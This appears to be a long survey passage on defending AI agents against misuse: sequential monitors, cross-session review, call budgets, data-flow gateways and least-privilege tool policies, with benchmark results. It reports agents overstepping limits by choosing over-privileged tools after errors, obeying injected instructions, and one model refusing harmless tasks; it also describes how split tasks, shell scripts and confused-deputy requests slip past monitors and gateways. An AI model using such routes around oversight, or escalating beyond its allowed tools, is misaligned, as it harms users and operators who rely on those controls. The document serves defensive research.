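Published results for sequential monitors differ widely. Chen and colleagues, who proposed the monitor in 2025, reported a defence success rate of 93% on their own benchmark of split tasks. In their August 2026 audit of input screens, Pratap and colleagues tested the monitor on 6,000 four-turn conversations, 1,000 for each of six models. Attacks succeeded in 2,526 conversations (42.1%), and the monitor flagged only 306 of these, a recall of 12.1%. It also flagged 523 of the other 3,474, which the audit reports as a false-positive rate of 15.1%. In this audit, the monitor therefore flagged conversations without a successful jailbreak at a slightly higher rate than those with one.

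Several differences between the tests help explain the gap. Chen and colleagues described a monitor that reads the conversation so far and compares a harm score with a threshold, but did not specify how to accumulate evidence across turns. The auditors supplied the CUSUM rule themselves, so their result applies to one version of the monitor.

The audit's recall also depends on the scorer, which was a keyword search in half of the conversations and a language model in the other half. An attacker can evade a keyword search by paraphrasing. The audit combines the results from both halves. If the keyword search detected nothing and successful attacks were evenly divided between the halves, the language model's recall would have been about 24%, double the combined figure but still far below 93%.

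Pratap and colleagues also argue that the individual steps in their attacks looked less suspicious than those in the original benchmark. The scoring also differed. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reports that the original test gave credit for any alarm at or before the step that made the harmful goal achievable. A monitor that flagged the opening message, before there was any evidence of harm, would have received full credit.

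The audit's 15.1% is not a reliable estimate of how often honest users would be interrupted. Its "clean" conversations are those that did not end in a jailbreak, so they could include attacks that the model refused or that an alarm stopped in time. Even if all 523 alarms in these conversations had prevented a jailbreak, the finding that the monitor missed most attacks would still hold, because it would have flagged only 829 of 3,049 dangerous conversations, or 27%.

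The audit's 42.1% attack success rate is much higher than the 13.3% for single prompts without a defence, but this also doesn't show that monitoring made the models less safe. The attacks were different, and the auditors did not run the multi-turn attacks without the monitor, so the rate without it could have been the same or higher.

### Raising the alarm in time

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations on a new benchmark of about 6,200 conversations between users, AI agents and tools. On split tasks, monitors that judged the agent's actions ranked a harmful conversation as more suspicious than a harmless one about 95% of the time. That is closer to the original 93% than to the audit's result. However, a language model generated the conversations and simulated the tools' replies.

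The monitors did poorly when Pramod and colleagues also scored the timing of the alarm. They counted an alarm as correct only if it came between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the action that completed the attacker's goal. In one example, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and sends the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt a user who had done nothing suspicious, and an alarm at message 71 would come too late. All of the monitors were poor at locating the harm in split tasks, so an operator who stops conversations automatically would often stop them at the wrong time. The operator could also interrupt many honest users, because the tests allowed monitors to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations.

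### Reviewing an account across sessions

A monitor that checks each conversation separately cannot connect a login page requested on Monday with an email requested on Thursday. The operator has to link both requests to the same user. Microsoft required Bing Chat users to sign in, partly to discourage abuse and to be able to act against people who broke its rules. Anthropic's 30-day retention of traffic on its most capable models serves a similar purpose.

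Isak and Dressman propose a system called Magnet that records what a user has obtained and ignores the reasons they gave. Experts first list the components that each type of attack requires. The system then marks each session with a 1 for every listed component that it produced and a 0 for the rest, and combines the sessions into an inventory for the user:

V = v_1 OR v_2 OR … OR v_n

A component stays in the inventory once any session has produced it. The system flags the user when the inventory contains a set fraction of the components for any attack. If a phishing kit has four components and the threshold is 75%, a user who obtains three of them in three separate sessions reaches the threshold, even with 100 unrelated sessions in between. Those three sessions would barely raise an average suspicion score. Isak and Dressman found that a rival method, which carries a compressed summary from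 session to session, worked less well when harmless sessions diluted the evidence or an attacker flooded the history with duplicates.

This kind of review is slow because the evidence appears only as the user obtains the parts. In the example, the user has three of the four components when the flag appears. A 50% threshold would flag the user sooner, but it would also flag many web developers, who have ordinary reasons to build login pages and write code that sends email. The inventory never shrinks, so long-standing customers would be increasingly likely to trigger a flag. Letting old entries expire would help them, but it would also help a patient attacker. Human investigation adds further delay, as in the 2025 espionage campaign, where account bans were spread over ten days.

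The operator has to analyse every user's sessions to find the few that belong together, so most of the people who lose privacy have done nothing wrong. A list of ones and zeros reveals less than a transcript, but it still records what a person has been working on. The operator also could not delete the underlying conversations immediately, because it would need them to check a flag before closing an account.

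Attackers can avoid the review by spreading their work over several accounts, a problem Isak and Dressman leave for future research. Attackers can also use several models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* notes that some criminals in the Talos logs switched models after a refusal. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) simulated an attacker who combines a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that does not. Detectors that judged single prompts were poor at spotting the attack, while those that tracked a user's queries over time were promising. But the strong model's provider would see only the harmless-looking questions, and the most incriminating part of the work could happen on the attacker's own computer.

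## Limits on chained tool calls

An agent can also do harm within a single task through a series of tool calls that each look harmless. In a tool chain, each call uses the result of the one before, as when an assistant searches a mailbox, opens a message it found and drafts a reply. Li, He and colleagues (2025) found in *STAC* that agents built on seven of eight models completed more than 90% of harmful chains made up of harmless-looking calls.

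The front-end carries out every call, so it can cap the number of calls, the running time, the money spent, and the depth of sub-agents (agents that the first one starts to do part of the job). It can also restrict which results may be used as input to which calls.

An assistant can leak a confidential salary file in three calls by reading it, summarising it and emailing the summary to an outsider. Many ordinary tasks take more calls than that. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) report an average of 4.9 tool calls in the plans a model wrote for AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. A cap low enough to stop the leak would therefore stop much of the assistant's normal work. In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) make the same point about rate limits, which cannot distinguish an attacker's call from a legitimate one if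 both are within the limit.

### What call and cost limits can stop

Caps on the number of calls are useful when each call adds to the harm, as in runaway loops, bulk data extraction and attacks on the operator's budget. If each call returns at most 50 customer records, a cap of 20 calls limits a thief to 1,000 records. The cap on records matters as much as the cap on calls, because without it a single call could return the whole database. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) enforce separate limits on tokens, calls, time per call, result size and total running time.

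Attacks on the budget are the best-studied case. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who controls one of an agent's tools and pads its results with useless text. Front-ends usually keep earlier results in the conversation, and the model's provider charges for processing them again at every later step. If the opening prompt has P tokens and each result adds T tokens, N model calls process a total of

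N × P + (N(N − 1)/2) × T

tokens of input. With P and T both at 1,000, ten calls process 55,000 tokens and 20 calls process 210,000, so doubling the number of calls nearly quadruples the bill. The most expensive attack session that Zhang and colleagues priced cost $3.40, compared with 2.5 cents for the most expensive harmless one.

Researchers tested a combination of limits on prompt size, prompt growth from one step to the next, the number of tool calls and total cost. The combination stopped all 41 recorded attacks at strict, moderate and relaxed settings. The test directly measured call budgets as a security control, but the call limit itself contributed little. When the researchers replayed the attacks against a revised version of the system, the growth limit triggered first in 40 cases and the size limit in the remaining one.

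Recorded attacks can't adapt to defenses. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) tested adaptive cost attacks against caps on tokens and tool calls. The attacks still succeeded against most models by using as much of the budget as the caps allowed. A cap therefore limits the loss but doesn't prevent the attack.

Fixed caps can badly disrupt honest users' work. The moderate setting in Zhang and colleagues' system allowed five consecutive turns with tool calls and interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows of eight to 12 steps. When the researchers made this limit depend on how fast the retained text was growing, it interrupted none of them, although the cost limit still stopped seven.

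In a separate test, only 13 of 24 tasks finished under a fixed budget of ten cents. The budget cut off nine others after each had passed nine of its ten milestones. When a schedule released up to 16 cents as software verified progress, 22 tasks finished, but the higher ceiling may explain the improvement.

Stopping an agent near the end of a task wastes the work already done, but allowing unlimited retries gives an attacker more chances to run up costs. Chen and colleagues compromise by giving each subtask a single token budget that retries cannot renew. An interrupted subtask can draw on a shared recovery pool, which the front-end never refills. Before each model call, the front-end also reserves the largest number of tokens the call could use, so one long answer can't exceed the budget. By contrast, the cost limit that Zhang and colleagues tested takes effect only after a call has exceeded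 it.

A cap on each agent is not enough if agents can start others. In AgentCap, the system that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao propose, an agent needs a signed permission for each call and can pass a limited version to a sub-agent. If the parent's permission allows b calls, expires at time e and allows d further levels of delegation, the child's values must satisfy

b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

The number of remaining levels falls with each delegation, so the chain has to end. But b′ ≤ b limits each child separately, so a parent with ten calls could still give ten to each of three children. The front-end therefore also needs to cap the total for the whole group.

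Few tool developers have built in such limits. Zhang and colleagues audited the code of 95 public repositories for MCP tool servers and related software. They found that 17 had a working safeguard of any of the four kinds, and only one of those had a limit on cost. The maintainers of MCP's Python toolkit replied that the host application should limit what returns to the model, which leaves the task to the operator's front-end.

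All of these measurements concern spending. There seems to be no comparable test of whether a call budget alone protects against data theft. The salary example suggests that a budget would help only when the theft requires many calls.

### How ChainCaps follows data through a chain

To stop the salary leak, the front-end has to track where the data came from. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a tool gateway that attaches a list of permitted destinations to every value, such as a file, a search result or a summary. A destination can be narrow, such as one folder or web addresses with a given prefix.

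When a value first enters the system, it gets the list that the operator has assigned to its source. When a tool t combines the values x₁ to xₖ into a new value y, the gateway calculates

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

where B is a value's list, Pass(t) is the longest list that the tool's output may have, and ∩ keeps only the destinations common to all the lists. Before a call sends data anywhere, the gateway checks that the destination is on the list of every value that contributed to it.

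In this version of the salary example, the agent also fetches public pay figures for comparison, and the summarising tool adds no restrictions of its own.

| Step | Permitted destinations afterwards |
|---|---|
| Read the salary file | User's screen |
| Fetch public pay figures | User's screen, reports folder, outside email |
| Summarise both | User's screen |
| Email the summary to an outsider | Blocked, because outside email is not on the summary's list |

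The user can still read the summary on screen, but rewording, translating or reformatting it cannot make it eligible for email, because each step can only keep or shorten the list of allowed destinations. A call can go through without an override only if every source that contributed to it allowed that destination from the start. An override requires a signed, single-use token tied to that call and the data used in it.

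The gateway can't determine which parts of its context a model used to write a sentence. ChainCaps therefore keeps one list for the whole context, shortens it whenever restricted data enters, and applies it to everything the model writes afterwards. After reading the salary file, the agent could not email an outsider, even about lunch. The system wrongly blocked 45% of a set of difficult harmless scenarios, and starting afresh at the end of each task reduced this to 20%.

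### Testing ChainCaps

Jiang and colleagues tested five frontier models on 56 attack tasks and 26 harmless ones, running each task three times with ChainCaps and three times without it. Without it, every model completed all the harmless tasks.

| Model | Attack success without ChainCaps | Attack success with ChainCaps | Harmless tasks completed with ChainCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
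| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

Most of the attacks that still worked moved data where the gateway could not track it, for example by writing a script to run later or by passing data between commands inside a shell. An operator who gives an agent a shell therefore also needs controls in the operating system or the network.

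These results depend on accurate labels. The operator has to write the list for each data source, the destinations each tool can reach and the restrictions on its output. In a separate test, labels written by experts blocked every attack and let every harmless task finish. Labels written with the help of a checklist blocked 90.9% of attacks and also let every harmless task finish. Naive labels blocked only 27.3% of attacks and halved the number of harmless tasks that finished.

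Poor labels can let data out if the list is too long or stop legitimate work if it is too short. The percentages match ten and three attacks out of 11, so the test may have been small. It was probably also easier than the main test, in which a few attacks succeeded despite expert labels. A malicious tool server could also misdescribe its tool, so the operator cannot accept the labels it supplies without checking them.

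Jiang and colleagues allow for an attacker who can influence the user's prompts, documents, web pages or tool results, so the attacker in these tests was not always the user. Most of their 12 attack categories describe how the data escapes rather than who asked for it, so the results do not separately measure protection against a hostile user. The rule ignores who made the request and should apply equally to hostile users and outside attackers. But a hostile user who is allowed to see the summary on screen can copy it and send it from another device.

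The rule also doesn't prevent harm that involves no movement of data, such as when an agent deletes a file and later its only backup. AgentCap covers some of these cases with coarser rules that apply to whole permissions. An operator can require one permission before granting another, or forbid an agent from holding two at once, such as access to sensitive data and to outside email. AgentCap can also check where an important input came from, and refuse a payment if the recipient's name appears only in an untrusted document.

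Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao report no successful attacks against GPT-5.4 with AgentCap on AgentDojo or a second benchmark of injected instructions. For the two models they tested, agents with AgentCap completed the user's tasks during attacks at rates within 4.2 points of the unprotected agents. They wrote the policies for the benchmark's own tools, so an operator with hundreds of loosely documented tools should expect a larger gap.

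### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted data

CaMeL, a 2025 design, prevents injected instructions from adding calls to a chain. One model, the planner, receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program that sets out every call. A second model, which has no access to tools, handles untrusted content such as email text. Ordinary software runs the program and passes along the second model's output without showing it to the planner.

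If a user asks to send a colleague named Julie a summary of job applications, the program reads the applications, has the second model summarise them and sends the result to Julie. An applicant could hide an instruction to email the data elsewhere, but the program contains no such call and the planner never reads the instruction.

This does not restrain a hostile user, whose own request determines the plan. If the user asks the assistant to send the salary file to a competitor, the planner can write a program that does so. CaMeL can also attach rules to data, as ChainCaps does, and those rules could block the transfer.

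The separation can fail when agents give work to other agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave the job-application task to three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The coordinating agent pasted the summary into its instructions to the messaging agent. That agent's planner treated the whole text, including the hidden instruction, as a trusted request and added the email to its plan. The researchers' extension, multi-CaMeL, sends data through a separate channel that the receiving planner never reads.

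Across five models and 949 attacks per model, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with it and zero with the extension. Most of the successful attacks without CaMeL were against the older GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the test gives little evidence of how much protection CaMeL adds to a strong model. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5 might still fail against stronger, adaptive attacks.

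The drop in completed tasks is easier to see. The table shows the share of harmless tasks completed on two benchmarks: AssetOpsBench, which covers industrial equipment maintenance, and a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents.

| Model and benchmark | No CaMeL | CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, AssetOpsBench | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5, AssetOpsBench | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
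| GPT-4.1, AssetOpsBench | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Claude Fable 5, adapted AgentDojo | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5, adapted AgentDojo | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1, adapted AgentDojo | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |

Fable 5 scored low on the adapted AgentDojo partly because it refused many harmless tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that the loss in completed tasks tends to shrink as models improve and is modest for the strongest ones. That is true of the step from CaMeL to multi-CaMeL, but the total loss is larger. GPT-5.5 lost 20.6 points on the adapted AgentDojo, nearly a quarter of the tasks it had been completing, and Fable 5 lost about as many points on AssetOpsBench. ChainCaps lowered task completion by at most four points in its own test, though the harmless tasks in that test were different and probably easier.

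Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an ordinary agent that is asked to summarise a software issue, discovers that the issue depends on another one, and summarises both. An agent with a fixed plan can do this only if the plan already allows for it. Some agents also received data for the wrong dates or equipment and carried on, because their plans included no check for that.

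The problem is worse when an agent operates a graphical screen, where almost anything might appear. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL by having the planner write branches for every situation it could foresee, such as a cookie notice covering the page. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and about half of their steps never ran. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of ordinary frontier agents.

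Attackers can also exploit the plan's branches. A web page can't add a new action to the plan, but a fake cookie notice can trigger the branch that the planner wrote for clicking on cookie notices, and that click can take the agent to the attacker's malicious site.

CaMeL's data tracking also has gaps. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python, and that features of the language make it hard to guarantee where information flows. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge one such gap in their own version, which can leave a value marked as trusted even though untrusted data determined it.

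### Reviewing the whole sequence

An operator can instead let the agent choose its calls as it goes and have another model review the sequence before each call. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses a reviewer that receives the original request, up to 20 earlier steps and the full details of the proposed call. If the reviewer objects, the task ends and the agent can't try something else. An error or a timeout counts as an objection.

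This kind of review needs no labels and can recognise harm that ChainCaps would miss, such as the deletion of a file and its only backup. But its mistakes add up over a long task. If the reviewer wrongly blocks 1% of harmless calls, independently of one another, it ends about 5% of five-call tasks and 34% of 41-call tasks. A reviewer that receives only the last 20 steps may also see nothing wrong with emailing a summary of the salary file if the agent read it 25 steps ago, whereas a ChainCaps label would still be attached.

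Detectors built for chat are a poor choice for reviewing sequences of tool calls. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) reports that most existing detectors were trained on unsafe messages and perform poorly on sequences of actions. *StepGuard* (2026) trained a reviewer specifically for agents and examined 575 of its mistakes on recorded examples. Of the 307 false alarms, 43.6% were harmless uses of sensitive tools, so the reviewer was sometimes reacting to the tool rather than to how the agent used it. Catching the 268 misses often required connecting the user's intent, the authorisation and the consequences across several steps, which is the main reason to review a sequence.

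Fixed patterns could replace some of that judgement. *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) proposes blocking a call that sends data out within five calls of the agent reading sensitive information. This would catch the salary leak, but it could also stop a payroll clerk's assistant from sending the same file to the company's accountant. The paper presents a design with worked examples but does not measure how many attacks it would catch or how many legitimate tasks it would interrupt.

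The easiest option is to tell the agent to review its own calls. Li and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to weigh the harms and benefits of each call in light of the whole conversation, and tested it with the user as the attacker. Attack success on the first attempt fell from 87.4% to 58.6%. After two more messages from the attacker, it rose to 86.7%, compared with 93.4% without the instruction. Li and colleagues did not report how many honest requests the instruction made the agent refuse.

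A separate reviewer is harder to persuade if it receives only the request and the calls, not the user's arguments. The operator can reduce false alarms by sending the reviewer only calls with serious consequences, such as payments, deletions and outgoing messages. Letting the agent try a different step after a block would allow more legitimate tasks to finish, but it would also give an attacker another attempt.

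## Restricting which tools a model may call

Besides limiting how an agent chains tool calls, an operator can restrict which calls the agent can make at all. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its current task needs. For a model with tools, the principle applies at five levels: which tools the model sees, whether it may call a given tool now, what arguments (inputs) it may pass, how much data the call returns, and what access a sub-agent inherits.

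### One refund at five levels

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent with tools for looking up orders, issuing refunds and sending email. A signed-in customer writes that the £60 kettle in order 8841 arrived broken and asks for a refund.

| Level | Rule for this conversation | What the agent could do without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tools it sees | Order lookup, refund and email | Use the shop's price editor |
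| Calls allowed now | Refund only after a lookup shows that the order arrived in the last 30 days and has had no refund | Refund the same order twice |
| Arguments | This customer's orders, up to the price paid; email only to the address on the account | Refund a stranger's order, or pay out £6,000 |
| Data returned | Item, price, delivery date and refund status | Read card details and repeat them in an email |
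| Sub-agent's share | A sub-agent that writes the confirmation gets the email tool and one address | Issue refunds from the sub-agent |

A list of permitted tools covers only the top row. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of policy violations in which every offending call uses a tool the agent is allowed to use, so a gateway that checked only tool names would miss all of them.

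Rules about timing and arguments suit customer service because a shop or airline already has them in writing. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) put such rules in a gateway for simulated airline and retail agents built on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Although all the agents had the company's policy in their prompts, the gateway still had to refuse calls that lacked the customer's consent, involved an ineligible request or gave the wrong refund details. With 32 agents running at once, the median check took less than a millisecond.

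Fixing the order of tool calls in advance does not stop an attacker from changing their arguments. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, tested a smart-home agent protected by CaMeL, which sets the agent's plan before it reads untrusted data. The homeowner asked the agent to give a daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added a different ID to the message, and the agent gave the attacker access while following its plan exactly.

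Limiting the data a tool returns is harder than it looks. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, 2026) used mock versions of two business systems to test a boundary that keeps protected data away from the agent. In four answers, agents still reconstructed an exact value they had never received. In another trial, an agent learned about hidden records from the number of rows a filter returned. A shop that hides staff notes from the lookup tool should therefore also hide the number of notes.

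*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-designed system as one where an agent can never delegate more authority than it has. AgentCap's permissions follow this rule. But a sub-agent with few permissions can still ask another agent to act for it. Ji and colleagues demonstrated an attack in which a search agent from an untrusted source, with no access to the door lock, messaged the smart-lock agent and got it to open the door. Security engineers call the smart-lock agent in this case a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its authority for someone who has none. To prevent this in the shop, the gateway would have to refuse a refund that the email sub-agent requested, even when the main agent makes the call.

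### Asking the model to hold back

The simplest way to restrict tools is to leave them all visible and list the permitted ones in the system prompt. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, May 2026) compared this with a gateway that removes the other tools. The study used 200 tasks that pushed an agent to act outside its role, and a registry of 507 tools. In one task, a supposed chief financial officer messaged an analytics agent, telling it to override the access controls and refund $5,000.

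The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

| Model | All tools, no guidance | All tools, permitted ones listed in the prompt | Gateway removes forbidden tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Without guidance, the models could not know which tools were off limits, so only the middle column measures disobedience. The zeros follow from the design. If a model names a hidden tool anyway, perhaps because injected text supplied the name, the gateway refuses the call. This protection depends on correct labels for the tools and a trustworthy record of the agent's role. It also covers only the top row of the refund table, since an agent whose role includes payments could still refund the wrong order.

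The middle column probably understates how well prompting works. Uppala's test forced the models to call a tool every time, so they could not refuse. A separate test let models decline to call any tool, and included some requests that the permitted tools could not meet. When only the prompt restricted the models, Haiku made no call in 99% of these cases, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. The two tests used different requests, so the results of one can't be used to correct the other, but prompting may restrain a stronger model fairly well when it can refuse.

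Even with the prompt, Haiku still chose a forbidden tool in 22% of the tasks that included a false claim of authority, compared with 12% of those that named the forbidden operation directly.

The gateway refused no legitimate call and added about 1.5 milliseconds of latency. It still affected the agents' work, because a model behaves differently when it has a shorter list of tools. Llama completed 82.1% of 140 legitimate requests with the gateway, up from 77.9% with prompting, while Qwen's rate fell from 60.7% with prompting to 48.6% with the gateway. Haiku completed under 20% in every condition.

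Tests with injected instructions also provide evidence against relying on a model's own restraint. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 122 working tools for cloud servers, databases, email and files, with no gateway. Carefully written injections succeeded 84.8% of the time on average across four models. GPT-5 obeyed 90.2% of them when it chose its calls one at a time and 71.2% when it planned first. Newer models resisted injection much better in Anthropic's and Gray Swan's tests, but those tests used different attacks.

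### Choosing a more powerful tool than the task needs

Agents also overreach when nobody is attacking them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) tested agents in 544 scenarios with six tools each. All six tools could do the job, but three had far more power than it required. For example, an agent could change an employee's manager by using the ordinary personnel form or by writing directly to the company database. The ordinary tools returned a temporary error on the first try.

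Six of the eleven models used a high-privilege tool in more than 30% of scenarios while at least one ordinary tool was still untried. Tool failures made this more likely. GPT-5.2 picked a high-privilege tool first in only five scenarios, but it switched to one after one tool failed in 13 more and after two failed in another 35.

Ordinary safety training did not stop agents from choosing over-privileged tools. Yang and colleagues applied a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful tasks. One model's score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. A request to update a personnel record is harmless, so training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to teach it which tool to use.

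Yang and colleagues then compared a prompt instruction with training. The instruction told agents to use the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level after an error. It helped, but less so once tools had failed. The training rewarded agents for finishing with ordinary tools and penalised early use of powerful ones. It reduced Qwen3-8B's over-privileged choices from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no loss on general tests.

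An operator who rents a model can't retrain it, but can label its tools. In October, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios with a note on each tool that gave its type of access (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10 (*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*). The agent could ignore the note. The table shows how often five of the eight models used a high-privilege tool too early, and how often they finished without using one.

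| Model | Too early: no help | Labels | Instruction | Both | Finished safely: no help | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 40.6% | 29.8% | 16.2% | 6.4% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

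Labels alone mostly delayed the problem. Using a powerful tool counts as "too early" if the agent hasn't yet tried all three ordinary tools. With labels, Qwen3.5 often tried each ordinary tool once, got three temporary errors and then used a powerful tool, although retrying any ordinary tool would have worked. Adding the instruction to retry led to more safe finishes, though Kimi still used a high-privilege tool in 57.0% of scenarios. Claude's completion rate was low because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors instead of using a powerful tool.

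The results for Qwen3-8B suggest that a good prompt can work as well as retraining. Labels and the instruction together cut the model's early escalations by 71%, while Yang and colleagues' training cut them by 58%. The comparison is rough because the two groups measured different starting rates for the same model.

Parkinson and colleagues also tested whether the content of the labels mattered. A note about response time, in the same format, did not reduce early escalation in any model and significantly increased it in two. Labels with 30% of their costs replaced by random numbers kept most of their effect in the two models tested that way. These findings are useful to an operator who has to leave several tools available, but if the task never needs the direct database tool, removing it from the list is simpler and prevents the model from calling it.

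### How an enforced policy is written and checked

Few operators could write a policy by hand for each request, so most recent designs automate part of the work. Progent, MiniScope and SEAgent do this in quite different ways.

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) expresses a policy as rules that allow or forbid a tool call when its arguments meet certain conditions. For the broken kettle, one rule might allow a refund when the order is 8841 and the amount is at most £60. The gateway checks the rules that forbid a call first, then the rules that allow one, and blocks any call that matches neither. It normally returns the reason for blocking a call to the agent, which can then try something else.

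A language model writes the first version of the policy from the user's request and may propose changes as the agent learns more. Since an attacker could influence those proposals through a tool result, a separate program called a solver compares the old and new rules. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the gateway accepts a new policy P′ automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

so the new policy allows nothing that the old one did not. If the lookup shows that the customer paid only £48, the model can lower the limit to £48 at once. Raising it to £600 would need approval, from a person or from a rule that the operator has set. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6% of changes expanded the policy.

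Progent cut the success rate of injected instructions from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark. The attacks that still succeeded on the second benchmark mostly used tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of the tools the task needed. Task completion held up in both tests. Shi and colleagues did not separately count legitimate calls that the policy blocked.

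These results are weak evidence about the solver's guarantee, because the main tests automatically approved every expansion to imitate a careless user. The low attack rate shows that the model wrote good policies. The first policy, with no later changes, cut the rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Rejecting all expansions gave stronger protection than approving them, and careful human review brought the rate to zero. Progent also can't prevent harm done with permissions the task needs. Shi and colleagues excluded two attacks that steered the agent towards a different but genuine hotel, because booking a hotel was the task.

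Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, avoid having a language model write the policy. Services such as Gmail already group their functions into permissions, known as OAuth scopes, which users grant when they connect an outside app. MiniScope works out which permissions include others. The agent submits its planned calls, and a solver finds the smallest set of permissions that covers them by minimising

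Σ cost(v) × x(v)

where x(v) is 1 if the set includes permission v and 0 if it does not, and cost(v) is the number of functions that v unlocks. Every planned call needs at least one chosen permission that covers it. The problem is less trivial than it sounds, because more than one permission can authorise 24 of Google Calendar's 37 functions. When Zhu and colleagues gave the same job to leading commercial models, the models found the best answer in only 70 to 83% of cases.

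MiniScope asks the user to approve any permission that the agent does not already have, and a checker blocks calls outside the approved set. If a malicious email tells the agent to delete messages during a task that needs only reading and replying, the new plan requires a broader permission, which the user can refuse. The checks added 1 to 6% to the total running time. Zhu and colleagues did not measure attack success, task completion or wrongful denials, and their case for its security rests on an argument about its design. The protection is also coarse, because once a user has allowed the agent to send email, MiniScope does not control who receives it.

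Ji and colleagues' SEAgent is a form of mandatory access control, in which an administrator sets rules that ordinary users and programs can't change. The operator labels each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive it is, and whether its output is private or trustworthy. General rules refer to these labels, so a new tool needs labels but no new rules. One rule blocks a sensitive write if unfiltered outside content came earlier in the chain. This rule limits data flow, as those in ChainCaps do.

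With four such rules, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo or on a second injection benchmark. Without protection, 39.1% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. In one test of ordinary tasks, SEAgent wrongly blocked none of those that needed one or two tools and two (5.1%) of those that needed more. In both, the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Trusting Wikipedia would have prevented both errors, but it would be risky because anyone can edit it.

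In a second test, which used the module that carries information between turns, the share of correct calls fell from 73.0% to 68.3% on average. Ji and colleagues see no noticeable loss of usability, although the share for two-tool tasks fell from 74.4% to 50.0%. They also wrote the four rules with these kinds of attack in mind, so some unfamiliar attacks will probably get through. SEAgent allows any call that no rule covers, whereas Progent blocks it.

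### Trusted users and hostile users

Progent's tests assume that the user is honest, and its policy is based on the user's request. This works against injected instructions because the attacker's goal is not in that request. But the policy, like CaMeL's plan, does not restrain a hostile user. If a customer asked for a refund on a stranger's order, the policy would allow that refund, and the gateway, working as designed, would let it through.

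A rule fixed by the operator, such as "refund only orders on this customer's account", does not change with the request. It has the opposite weakness, because it must allow anything an honest customer might need. The table shows both kinds of policy applied to the shop.

| Event | Policy derived from the request | Policy fixed by the operator | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer asks for a refund on the broken kettle | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
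| Customer asks for a refund on a stranger's order | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Hidden text tells the agent to refund the customer's other recent order | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| Customer falsely claims that the kettle is broken | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

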